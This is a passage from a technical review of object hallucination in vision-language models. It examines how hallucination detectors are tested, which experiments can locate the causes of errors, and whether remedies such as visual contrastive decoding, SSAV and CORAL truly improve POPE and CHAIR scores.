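Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested seven earlier detectors on captions that six models wrote for 5,000 COCO images. They also tested a rule that treats an object as more likely to be a hallucination the later it first appears in the caption, without using the image or the words. Its average AUROC was 0.797, or 0.805 after dividing the position by the length of the caption. The best detector reached 0.813, and the entropy of the word probabilities reached 0.719.

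To see whether the detectors themselves rely on position, the researchers deleted all the sentences before an object, which moves the object forward. In a control, they replaced those sentences with uninformative text, which removes their content but keeps the object's position about the same. The difference between the two gives the share of the change in score that is due to position. The shares below are for LLaVA-1.5-13B:

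| Detector | What it measures | Average AUROC, six models | Change due to position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAR | attention to the image | 0.813 | 93% |
| PAS | attention to earlier words of the caption | 0.812 | 98% |
| GLSim | similarity to the image and the prompt | 0.795 | 67% |
| Contextual Lens | similarity to parts of the image | 0.732 | 20% |

They then kept the captions but replaced each image with a blank grey one. A detector that depends on the image should do no better than chance. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, SVAR and PAS did almost as well as before, while entropy fell to chance or below.

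Position in the description is a spurious cue for these detectors, as a street is for a model recognizing a hydrant. Position helps because models usually describe large, obvious objects first. When the researchers told LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest, least obvious things first, hallucinations came earlier, and the performance of SVAR and PAS dropped nearly to chance. The effect was weaker in some other models.

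Internal signals add some information beyond position. A simple classifier that combined all seven detectors with position had an AUROC of 0.89 for LLaVA-1.5-13B, compared with 0.83 for position alone.

Chen and colleagues did not test EUQ, HaloProbe or the Instruction Lens Score, but their results are relevant to all three. HaloProbe uses position explicitly, so a prompt that changes the order in which objects are described would make g misleading. Because g is separate, a developer could refit it for the new prompt and keep f. The Instruction Lens Score probably uses the image, because its AUROCs on COCO of 0.869 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.810 for Qwen3-VL are higher than the 0.847 and 0.742 that Chen and colleagues got from position and caption length. However, the captions differed between the studies, and about 21% of Qwen3-VL's object mentions were hallucinated in Chen's compared with 11%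 in Lai's. Position is irrelevant to EUQ's one-word answers, but a test would need to rule out that the answer word alone explains EUQ's results.

### How to test a detector fairly

A fair test of an error detector should measure how much it adds to simple predictors combined. For image descriptions, these predictors are the word's position, its probability, how often the caption repeats it and how common the object is. The blank-image test then shows whether the detector depends on the image, and changing the order of description shows whether it depends on the usual prompt.

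The test images should also come from a different source than the training images and include kinds of object that were absent from the detector's training data. HaloProbe's main test used COCO for both, with labels from CHAIR, so the detector could learn CHAIR's mistakes and score well by repeating them. Chen and colleagues left out the word "orange" because CHAIR often mistakes the colour for the fruit. The Instruction Lens Score requires no training, but its AUROC for LLaVA-1.5 still fell from 0.869 on COCO to 0.763 on Objects365.

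For practical use, an evaluator should go beyond AUROC by setting the warning threshold on separate images, then reporting what share of the errors the detector catches and how many of its warnings are false. When hallucinations are rare, most warnings can be false even if the detector is fairly accurate, as can also happen with the language models that judge free-form descriptions.

Detectors also need to be retested as models improve, because the remaining errors may be harder to detect. Lai and colleagues tested a version of LLaVA whose further training had reduced hallucinated mentions from about 22% to 7%. Their score's AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.801, and GLSim's fell from 0.832 to 0.724. Increasing a model's size may not have the same effect. Huang and colleagues found that EUQ did well on the smallest and largest of four InternVL models (4 and 38 billion parameters) and less well on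 the two in between.

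## Finding the cause of an error

An error detector can flag a false "yes" without revealing why the model gave it. If a model reports a fire hydrant in an empty street, its vision encoder may have blurred a red bollard into something like a hydrant, or the street may have outweighed a perfectly clear view of the bollard. To tell such causes apart, an evaluator has to change one thing at a time and see whether the answer changes. Researchers have proposed five main explanations:

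| Explanation | Experiment | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| The vision encoder loses the detail | Train a classifier on the encoder's output | The classifier can't tell the cases apart |
| The language model doesn't use the detail | Compare that classifier with the full model | The classifier is right where the model is wrong |
| A prior outweighs the detail | Keep the object and change the question or the surroundings | The answer changes |
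| Training data tied the objects together | Train copies of a model on data that differ only in how often the objects appear together | Errors rise and fall with the data |
| Attention to the image fades as the answer grows | Change the attention at a fixed point in the answer | Errors rise or fall |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A prior may come from the training data, and a language model could leave detail unused because its attention fades. A single error can also have two causes, if either a sharper picture or a weaker prior would have prevented it. How developers score models may explain why a model guesses instead of abstaining, but not what misled it about a particular picture.

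### Images that look alike to CLIP

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, an influential early study, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) pointed to the image encoder as a cause of errors. They searched for pairs of images that CLIP encodes as similar vectors but DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, encodes as different ones. For each of these "CLIP-blind pairs", they wrote a question about a visible difference and gave a model credit only if it answered correctly for both images. Every model they tested, including GPT-4V, had difficulty with these simple questions.

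Information theory gives a precise version of the argument. Let D be the detail in question, V the encoder's output and Y the model's answer. For a fixed question, the model receives the image only through V, so

I(D; Y) ≤ I(D; V).

The language model's answer can't contain more information about a detail in the image than the encoder's output does. If the encoder produced identical outputs for two images, no language model could tell them apart from those outputs.

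The two images in a CLIP-blind pair have similar but not identical vectors, and the small difference may be enough for a vision-language model to tell them apart. CLIP also represents each image with a single vector for matching, whereas most vision-language models use a separate vector for each patch. The patch vectors may preserve a detail that the single vector loses.

*A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested CLIP on objects from POPE's random set by having it choose between a sentence naming an object in the image and one naming an absent object. CLIP was right 83.3% of the time, while LLaVA, which uses CLIP as its encoder, scored 91.3% on the same set. LLaVA gets all its information about the image from CLIP, so unless LLaVA's priors made up the difference, CLIP's patch features must contain information that its matching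 score doesn't reflect. A poor matching score is therefore weak evidence that the encoder has lost information.

### F-CLIPScore

Oh and Hwang (2026), in *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?*, make a similar case against blaming the encoder. They use OHD-Caps, a test in which a system has to pick the one caption without hallucinated objects. An earlier study had taken CLIP's low accuracy on this test as a sign that the encoder was too weak. Oh and Hwang kept the encoder and changed only how CLIP scores each caption. Their F-CLIPScore averages CLIP's score for the whole sentence with its scores for the N nouns in it:

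F-CLIPScore = [score(sentence) + Σ score(nounᵢ)] / (N + 1).

Suppose a correct caption scores 0.30 as a sentence and its two nouns score 0.24 and 0.26. A false caption that adds a chair scores 0.31 as a sentence, but "chair" alone scores 0.15. Ordinary CLIP ranks the false caption higher, while F-CLIPScore gives the correct one 0.27 and the false one 0.24.

| Method | COCO | Flickr30k | NoCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
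| Ordinary CLIP score | 22.6% | 22.6% | 12.4% |
| F-CLIPScore, no training | 62.2% | 62.2% | 46.6% |
| Ordinary score after training on OHD-Caps | 84.0% | 89.2% | 85.2% |

Since the image vectors are the same in the first two rows, they seem to have contained the information all along. However, F-CLIPScore may give higher scores to captions with fewer nouns, whatever the picture shows. If every sentence scored 0.30 and every noun 0.22, a caption with two nouns would get 0.247 and one with four would get 0.236. Some of the false captions in OHD-Caps differ from the correct one by an added object, so this bias alone would produce some of the right answers. Repeating the test with the images shuffled would show how many.

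The other evidence is weaker. Oh and Hwang used F-CLIPScore to filter the data for the first stage of LLaVA's training, and accuracy on POPE, where guessing would give 50%, rose from 50.6% to 55.5%. That was the best result from five filter settings, and the other four gave between 50.1% and 51.8%. In the first version of their paper, *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See* (2025), they called the encoder's capacity "already enough" to detect hallucination. In the published version, they call it "not necessarily a major limiting factor" and restrict the claim mainly to choosing among captions. The evidence supports this narrower claim better.

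A language model can also partly make up for a weak encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) blocked some of the attention inside three models built on CLIP, so that the visual tokens carried less information about their surroundings. The language model largely recovered the lost performance.

### Detail that the language model leaves unused

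The most direct test of unused detail compares a model with its own encoder. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, did this for six visual tasks. In three of them, one image has a marked point and another has four candidates, and the task is to find the matching point. The researchers solved these without a language model by choosing the candidate whose patch vector was most similar to that of the marked point. They then put the same task to a vision-language model with the same frozen encoder. The results for CLIP were:

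| Task | Guessing | Direct readout of CLIP | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in two views of a scene | 25% | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Same part of two similar objects | 25% | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Parts with the same use | 25% | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| Nearer of two objects | 50% | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Same style of art | 50% | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
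| Different object among three or four | 25–33% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

On most tasks, the full model did barely better with the image than without it. The readout did much better than the full model on five of the six tasks, though on the task about parts with the same use it was itself close to guessing. The useful information was still present most of the way through the language model, so the connector had not destroyed it.

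The comparison favours the readout, because the researchers gave it the exact patches to compare, whereas the full model had to interpret the instructions, find the labelled points and choose a letter. For judging distance, the readout also had extra training on depth. To see which part limited the full model, Fu and colleagues trained the encoder, the connector and the language model in turn on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Training the language model gave the largest gains on most tasks, while tuning the prompt gave only small ones. This training experiment is stronger evidence than the readout alone, because it changes one component at a time, but the training may have taught the language model the unusual task format as well as how to use the image.

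Matching points is also a very different task from recognising a hydrant. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that models do much better with things that have names than with things that don't, even when the encoder represents both equally well. Once a model has learned a name for a shape, it can compare labels instead of visual details. Detail that the encoder captures but the model doesn't use may therefore matter less for common objects than the table suggests. For spurious cues, the SpurLens test of Qwen2-VL's encoder showed that some of the bias was already present there.

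It is less clear where in the language model the information disappears. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information about the outlines of objects increases over the first two thirds of the layers and then drops steeply, while Fu and colleagues saw sharp drops mainly in the last layer and only on some tasks. In *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), Chandhok, Fan and colleagues also trained classifiers at each stage and compared them with the model's answers. This is a good way to locate such a loss in a particular model.

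### Misleading text about an unchanged picture

To test for a prior, an evaluator can keep the picture fixed and change the text. *DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with 124 computer-generated scenes. Each scene contains an object that doesn't fit, and a second version of the scene lacks an object that does. The neutral question is whether the object is in the image. Three misleading versions begin with "I suspect", "I believe" or "I am certain" that it isn't there. For absent objects, the misleading versions presumably claim that the object is there, but the paper prints only the denials.

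Separately, the researchers varied how visible the object was by showing the model the whole scene, the object with its neighbours, or the object alone. They asked the neutral question each time. They tested only objects that were present, so the results can help explain misses but not a false "yes".

Two scores sum up the results. PerceptionAbility is 100 minus the average miss rate in the two closer views. PriorRobust uses the error rates e₀ to e₃ at the four levels of misleading text:

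A = (e₀/2 + e₁ + e₂ + e₃/2) / 3

PriorRobust = 100 − (A for misses + A for false alarms) / 2.

| Model | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 89.1 | 36.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 85.5 | 65.7 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 87.9 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
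| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7 | 91.5 |

The models differ much more in resisting misleading text than in recognising objects up close. InstructBLIP recognised 89% of objects in the closer views, but its other scores imply that it wrongly answered "yes" to 93% of questions about absent objects. Within the InternVL series, robustness rose sharply from 2 to 8 billion parameters but did not rise further at 78 billion.

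Both scores can be misleading. A model that always answers "yes" would have a PerceptionAbility of 100. PriorRobust mixes the effect of the text with ordinary errors. If misses rise from 10% to 30%, 50% and 70%, A is 40%, but it is also 40% for a model that misses 40% at every level and isn't affected by the text. The change from e₀ to e₃ would measure the effect of the text more directly. The figures for the three closed models are also inconsistent. GPT-5.2's precision implies a false-alarm rate of 3%, its accuracy implies 7%, and its share of "yes" answers implies 17%.

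Wang and colleagues also tested four InternVL models on every combination of the four levels of text and three views. Misses rose with firmer text in every view and fell with closer views at every level of text. Changing either the prior or the visibility could therefore have corrected many of these errors, so it makes little sense to single out one of them as the real cause.

The text in DO-Bench is a claim by the user, and a model may follow that claim for reasons unrelated to the objects it has learned to associate with, say, a kitchen. The test shows that text can override an image, but a scene that suggests an object might have a different effect. ORIC is closer to that case because it divides an image into the object's region and its context.

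### Animals with an extra leg

A prior can also come from what a model learned in training. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed one element in pictures of familiar things and asked neutral questions about them. They gave birds a third leg and dogs a fifth, added a stripe to the Adidas logo, removed a star from a flag and took a piece off a chessboard. Five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, they averaged 17.1% accuracy, and 75.7% of their answers matched the usual version. Accuracy on the altered animals was 2.1%, although people could count the legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds.

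The perfect score on ordinary pictures doesn't prove that the models can count, because a model that recognises a dog can answer "4" without looking at its legs. To separate the influence of the familiar object from poor counting, Vo and colleagues removed the background, which for an animal meant keeping little more than its legs. Average accuracy over all the tasks rose by 21 points to 38.1%, while the share of answers that matched the usual version fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. Accuracy rose by less than this share fell because the models often miscounted instead of giving the usual number.

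Vo and colleagues also tested whether the encoder of a small LLaVA-OneVision model captures the number of legs. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's output distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.3% accuracy. The full model was right only 49.7% of the time, because it answered "4" for nearly every animal. They conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detects. But the image generator had added the fifth leg in a separate editing step, so the classifier may have partly detected traces of editing. One could test this with pictures edited without changing the number of legs.

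For comparison, they repeated the experiment with four or five plain rectangles, for which there is no memorised number. The classifier scored 99.4% and the full model 65.5%. The gap was 34 points for rectangles and 46 for animals, so most of it appeared even without a memorised number. In this small model, the full model's failure to use visual detail seems to matter at least as much as the prior.

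A prior can also come from the picture itself. In another task, models had to count the marks in the one cell of a grid that broke a regular pattern. More than half of the wrong answers gave the number that the pattern predicted. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found a similar effect with classic optical illusions, where many models kept the same answer even after a change to the picture reversed the correct one.

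Larger models had no advantage. Qwen2.5-VL gave the usual answer 53% of the time with 7 billion parameters and 68% with 72 billion. GPT-5 reached 30.7% accuracy overall and 84.7% on chess pieces, but only 4.8% on animals. Moondream-2B, a small model trained specifically to count, scored 74.4% on the animals, so the failure is not inherent in vision-language models. However, Moondream-2B failed every question about the patterned grids.

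### Replacing an object in a photograph

In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's recognition of an object depends on other objects that often appear with it in photographs. They used an image generator to make 1,387 altered versions of 757 COCO photographs, each with an unlikely object in place of a likely one. In one example, a bear replaces the skier, and the model may then overlook the skis. They then asked models about three kinds of object: the remaining companion (the skis), the new object (the bear) and absent objects that often appear with the one removed.

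If the removed object had helped the model recognise its companion, recall of the companion should fall. If the removed object had led the model to report absent objects, those false alarms should fall too.

| Model | Companion found, original | Companion found, altered | Correct "no", original | Correct "no", altered | New object missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 90.9% | 86.4% | 81.1% | 82.2% | 6.8% |
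| Kimi-VL-A3B | 91.0% | 85.6% | 75.2% | 85.4% | 7.4% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 88.9% | 86.1% | 72.4% | 79.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.0% | 68.2% | 97.6% | 98.1% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.1% | 75.5% | 91.0% | 92.5% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.9% | 73.8% | 87.4% | 87.7% | 21.4% |

Both effects appeared in all nine models. On average, recall of the companion fell by 4.1 points and correct "no" answers rose by 2.7, though the rise was half a point or less in four models. Both changes are much smaller than the gaps SpurLens found on COCO, probably because SpurLens compares different photographs and keeps the largest of many gaps. Even the 4.1-point drop may be an overestimate, because the editing could have damaged part of the companion. Xu and colleagues checked by hand for poor edits, but a control that replaces the object with another of the same kind would measure the damage.

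The last column is harder to interpret because it has no comparison with the same objects in their usual surroundings. A general tendency to answer "no" explains Qwen2.5-VL's results better than Xu and colleagues' suggestion, based on its 27.3%, that newer models may rely more on spurious correlations. Qwen also missed 30% of the companions in the original photographs, and replacing the likely object changed its answers less than those of most other models.

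Causal-HalBench changes the test images, so it can show that a model relies on one object to detect another, but not that the training data created this link. Showing that would require training otherwise identical models on collections in which, say, 50% or 95% of hydrants stand in a street, and then comparing their false alarms. None of these studies does this for a vision-language model. The Waterbirds experiment trained a model on a known correlation, but that model was a classifier and didn't write answers. The fine-tuning in DASH showed that new training examples can reduce false alarms, but it didn't show what had caused them.

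### Does attention to the image fade?

A model's attention weights add up to 1, so every new word of an answer competes with the image. If all tokens got equal weight, an image of M visual tokens would get

M / (M + t)

of the attention after t text tokens. For 256 visual tokens, that share falls from 93% after 20 text tokens to 56% after 200. Real weights are far from equal, but the example shows why errors might increase as a description gets longer.

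The observational studies disagree about whether models attend less to the image when they hallucinate an object. *IKOD* (2025) measured eight models and found that hallucinated objects came later in captions than real ones, and that the models' attention to the image was 0.1% to 9.7% lower for them. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) found about the same attention for real and hallucinated objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and concluded that too little attention isn't the cause. Zohrabi and colleagues, who had shown that position can reverse the comparison, found that repetition also distorts it. A model attends more to the image when it first mentions an object than at later mentions, and it usually mentions hallucinated objects only once. When they compared first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention largely disappeared.

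All three results are correlations. Equal attention doesn't rule out attention as a cause, since a model can give a region the same weight but still extract the wrong information from it. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) found that the deeper layers often attended to the right part of the image even when the answer was wrong.

Other studies intervene:

- *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (2026) switched off individual attention heads, the units that each compute their own set of weights. Removing certain heads made hallucinated words much less likely, and these heads favoured text over the image more than others did.
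- *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2025) changed the attention to the image and to the text directly, and found that more attention to the image reduced the influence of priors.
- *Focus Matters* (2026) changed the information from visual tokens that received little attention. Replacing it with an average lowered the log-probability of hallucinated words by 0.156, or their probability by about 14%, with much less effect on real objects.
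- Liu et al. masked the image so that the regions favoured by the deeper layers stood out, which improved accuracy in four families of models.

These experiments show that attention affects the answers, but not that fading attention caused the original errors, because a change can reduce errors without reversing their cause. Shortening captions also reduces them. Late errors may also come from the model's own earlier words. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) found that correcting a hallucination in an early sentence reduced later ones. To tell these causes apart, an evaluator could compare errors when the mention of an object follows a long neutral passage and when it follows an equally long passage that suggests the object. If fading attention causes the errors, both passages should lead to more errors than a short one.

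### Tracing one false "yes"

Suppose that a model answers "yes" to "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?" for a street with a red bollard and no hydrant. After confirming that the hydrant really is absent, the evaluator can run four tests:

| Test | If the answer becomes "no" | If it stays "yes" | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop the picture to the bollard and enlarge it | The street misled the model, or the bollard was too small to make out | The bollard looks like a hydrant to the model, or the model tends to answer "yes" | Cropping changes both the context and the size |
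| Keep the bollard at its original size and grey out the rest | The street contributed to the error | The street isn't necessary for the error | The grey picture is itself out of distribution |
| Neutralise the question | The wording contributed to the error | The wording isn't necessary for the error | No wording is completely neutral |
| Train a classifier on the encoder's output | If it finds no hydrant, the useful detail was available | If it finds one, the encoder may have lost the detail | A weak classifier can miss detail, and a biased one can rely on the street |

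Choosing the region to crop is harder for a false "yes" than for a miss, because there is no hydrant to crop to. The evaluator can ask the model to mark the hydrant's position, or divide the picture into overlapping parts and test each one. The first two tests are most useful together. If the model answers "no" to the enlarged crop but still answers "yes" to the small bollard on grey, the bollard was probably too small in the original picture. The evaluator can also cover the bollard with pavement and leave the street intact. If the model still reports a hydrant, the bollard isn't necessary for the error.

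The evaluator should avoid hinting that a hydrant is present and offer a balanced choice, such as "Is the red object a hydrant or a bollard?", then reverse the order in a second run. Asking about an unrelated absent object, such as a giraffe, shows whether the model generally tends to answer yes. The classifier needs photographs of hydrants and bollards both in streets and elsewhere, in equal proportions, or it may learn the street as a spurious cue. Even if the classifier succeeds, the language model may be unable to use the information in that form, or may have used it but given more weight to the street.

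A yes-or-no answer can hide partial effects, so it is better to compare the probability p of "yes" in log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)]. Suppose p is 90% at first, 80% with only the question made neutral and 40% with only the street greyed out. The log-odds fall from 2.2 to 1.4 and −0.4 respectively, so the question contributes about 0.8 and the street about 2.6. If the two effects are independent, making both changes should lower the log-odds by 3.4, to about −1.2, or a probability of 23%. A different result would mean that the question and the street interact. If a closed model's probabilities aren't available, the share of "yes" answers over many tries is a rough substitute.

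The result applies to one picture, and testing a few dozen similar ones would show whether the cause is general. Fading attention is an unlikely explanation because the model answered with a single word, so it had generated no earlier text that could draw attention away from the image. The four tests can't settle the role of the training data, because evidence that the model relies on the street doesn't show where it learned to do so.

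## Judging whether a remedy works

Each proposed cause of hallucination suggests a remedy. If a prior outweighs the image, a developer can try to weaken the prior, and if an object is too small to make out, the model can enlarge that part of the image. Developers usually judge such remedies by the model's scores on POPE or CHAIR, but both can improve without the model getting better at telling present objects from absent ones.

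### Where each remedy acts

The main remedies change different parts of the process:

- Preference training changes the model itself, using pairs of better and worse answers.
- Fine-tuning on hard examples also changes the model, as in the DASH, ORIC and SpuriVerse experiments.
- Changed decoding leaves the model alone and alters the scores from which it picks each word. Related methods alter its internal states.
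- A detector check uses a separate vision model to look for each object that the answer mentions.
- Image tools let the model crop, enlarge or measure the picture before it answers.

A common form of preference training is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Suppose that answer a describes a plate of broccoli correctly and answer b adds a fork that isn't there. DPO minimises

−log σ(β [log(p(a)/p₀(a)) − log(p(b)/p₀(b))]),

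where p is an answer's probability under the model in training, p₀ is its probability under the original model, β is a constant and σ squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start, p equals p₀ and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of a and halves that of b, the loss with β = 1 falls to 0.22. But the loss depends only on which answer is preferred, not on why. If the preferred answers are usually shorter or more cautious, the model can lower its loss by writing less or by answering "no" more often.

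### How visual contrastive decoding works

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), from 2024, is the best-known form of changed decoding. The model scores every candidate word w twice, once with the image and once with a copy covered in noise. The adjusted score is

s′(w) = (1 + α) × s(w | image) − α × s(w | noisy image),

where α is usually 1. With the details hidden, the model should rely more on its priors, so subtracting the second score should remove their influence. Here is one invented step, in which the table in the picture has a cup on it but no fork:

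| Candidate word | Score, image | Score, noisy image | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| fork | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2 × 2.0 − 2.2 = 1.8 |
| cup | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2 × 1.8 − 0.8 = 2.8 |

If we consider only these two words, the probability of "cup" rises from 45% to 73%. VCD also excludes any word that was originally less than a tenth as probable as the most likely word. This "plausibility constraint" keeps the subtraction from making nonsensical words likely.

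The example works because the noise makes "cup" less likely and "fork" more likely. The same adjustment can cause an error when the model is asked whether there is a hydrant and there is none. If "no" leads "yes" by 0.5 with the image and by 2 with the noisy copy, where nothing is recognizable, the adjusted lead is 2 × 0.5 − 2 = −1, so the correct "no" becomes a false "yes".

### A higher score without better sight

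Signal detection theory separates a model's sensitivity, which is how well it tells present objects from absent ones, from its threshold for saying "yes". If the evidence for present and absent objects follows two normal curves of equal width, the sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations.

A model with 80% hits and 5% false alarms has d′ ≈ 2.5. Lowering its threshold until it has 90% hits raises false alarms to about 11% on the same curves. On a balanced test, accuracy rises from 87.5% to about 89% and F1 from 86.5% to about 89%, even though sensitivity hasn't changed and the model hallucinates more than twice as often. A developer who reported only accuracy and F1 could present this as a successful remedy for hallucination.

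### Why contrastive decoding scored well on POPE

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that this is roughly what VCD does. They compared it with two sham remedies that have nothing to do with hallucination. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close, which simply lowers the threshold. They report accuracy and the share of "yes" answers, from which one can work out the hits and false alarms. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO:

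| Method | Hits | False alarms, random | Accuracy, random | False alarms, co-occurring | Accuracy, co-occurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 76% | 2% | 87.1% | 9% | 83.6% |
| VCD | 85% | 8% | 88.6% | 21% | 81.9% |
| Sham prompt | 78% | 3% | 87.6% | 10% | 83.7% |
| Sham threshold | 84% | 5% | 89.6% | 17% | 83.6% |

VCD more than doubled the false alarms in both sets. Its accuracy rose on the random set only because the model had answered "yes" too rarely before, so the extra hits outnumbered the extra false alarms. The sham threshold gave nearly as many hits with fewer false alarms. The noisy copy evidently made the model answer "no" more often instead of making it hallucinate, as in the hydrant example. The model answered "yes" to 28% of the random set's questions when given only the noisy copies, compared with 39% for the original images.

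The plausibility constraint explains other gains. In many studies of contrastive decoding, the model samples, drawing each word at random according to its probability, whereas greedy decoding always takes the most probable word. In one example from Yin and colleagues, the model gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling would produce a wrong "yes" about one time in eleven. The constraint excludes "yes" because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%, and the model then always gives the right answer. On questions from GQA, another image collection, the constraint alone raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points over plain sampling, and VCD with the constraint raised it by 1.3 to 2.8 points. So the constraint accounts for about 70% of VCD's average gain there, somewhat less than the "nearly all" the paper claims.

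Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, extended the comparison to free descriptions by newer models. The table shows the share of captions that named an absent object (CHAIRₛ):

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
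| Sampling with the constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Anyone can switch to greedy decoding without adding computation, and it beat VCD in all three models. Replacing VCD's adjustment in LLaVA with random noise of similar size lowered the share from 57.2% to 51.4%.

The researchers also looked at POPE questions to which LLaVA answered "yes". VCD pushed the answer further towards "yes" for 96.5% of the hallucinated objects. The average shift in log-odds was 3.3 for hallucinated objects and 3.6 for real ones. Adding one constant to the log-odds of every question raised accuracy from 85.5% to 86.9%, more than any of three contrastive methods did. The researchers chose the best constant using the same questions, but overfitting can hardly explain the gain because they fitted only one number to 9,000 questions.

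Their conclusion that the adjustments carry no information about hallucination fits VCD better than self-introspective decoding (SID), which contrasts the full image with its least useful visual tokens. SID pushed answers about real objects towards "yes" by 3.1 and answers about hallucinated ones by 1.6, so its adjustment distinguished them to some extent. The adjustment may just be larger where the model was already more confident, in which case it adds no new information.

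### Checking objects with a detector

Three methods from September and October 2026 try other approaches. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, use an object detector, OWL-ViT, which searches an image for whatever a short text names. Their method, SSAV, asks the detector for the same object in four wordings, such as "a photo of a dog" and "dog in the scene". It then computes

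S = √(average detection score × spatial agreement).

Spatial agreement, S, is high if the four wordings lead to the same region and that region is a clearly better match than the next best. A patch of texture that happens to match one wording should therefore get a low S. For yes-or-no questions, the method adds λ(S − τ) to the model's log-odds of "yes", where λ and τ are constants. For captions, it deletes each object whose S is too low.

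The researchers tested SSAV on three models from 2023: LLaVA-1.5-7B, mPLUG-Owl2 and MiniGPT-4. LLaVA's accuracy on POPE, averaged over three image collections, rose from 79.9% to 83.1% with co-occurring objects and from 84.8% to 86.6% with common ones, but fell from 90.3% to 88.5% with random ones. The published accuracy and F1 imply that its hit rate fell from about 90% to 80% for all three kinds of object, while its false-alarm rate with co-occurring objects fell from about 31% to 14%. By the normal-curve formula, changing only the threshold for answering "yes" could have raised accuracy with co-occurring objects to about 82%, so roughly two of the three points could have been gained without a detector.

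The captions provide better evidence, because Ren and colleagues included a control. SSAV lowered the share of LLaVA's captions that mentioned an absent object from 49.4% to 32.8%. Deleting the same number of objects at random lowered it only to 43.4%, so the detector's choice of what to delete mattered. But SSAV deleted 464 objects, and the captions contained at most 411 hallucinated or ambiguous ones, so at least 53 of the deleted objects were in the pictures. The true number is probably much higher, since about a third of the captions still mentioned an absent object.

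How much harm a correction does depends on its strength. On GQA's co-occurring set, λ = 2 fixed 240 wrong answers but made 109 right ones wrong. Raising λ to 5 lowered recall from 85% to 72%. The baseline score also matters a great deal. Untreated LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 77.7% on this set in SSAV's tests but 80.9% in those of Yin and colleagues. That 3.2-point difference is as large as SSAV's average gain with co-occurring objects.

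### Comparing two noisy copies

CORAL, which Liu, Tian and Xie (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, propose, makes two noisy copies of an image by adding a random pattern to one and subtracting it from the other. Let D₊ and D₋ be the amounts by which a word's score falls with each copy. Then

M = |D₊ + D₋| − |D₊ − D₋|.

If hiding detail lowers the score of "broccoli" by 2.0 and 1.6, M is 3.6 − 0.4 = 3.2. If the changes for another word are random, such as 0.5 and −0.4, M is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Random values of M should fall equally often above and below zero, so the number of words below −s estimates how many words above s are false. CORAL picks the lowest s that keeps the estimated share of false words at or below 10%.

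One weakness of the formula is that it ignores the direction of the change. Suppose the score of "fork" rises by 2.0 and 1.6 when noise hides the table. Then D₊ and D₋ are −2.0 and −1.6, and M is again 3.2. CORAL would accept a word that becomes more likely as the evidence disappears, which is the pattern VCD treats as a sign of hallucination.

The reported gains are nevertheless large. With co-occurring objects from COCO, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 88.3% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, from 83.2% to 93.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 84.6% to 91.0% for InternVL3-8B. Several figures call for caution:

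- By the paper's own measure, the share of false objects was already between 9.0% and 9.9% without CORAL, so staying below 10% proves little.
- POPE asks about the same present objects in all three sets, yet untreated LLaVA-OneVision found 75% of them in the random set and 51% in the co-occurring one.
- With CORAL, Qwen2.5-VL did better on co-occurring objects than on random ones (90.6%), the reverse of the usual order.
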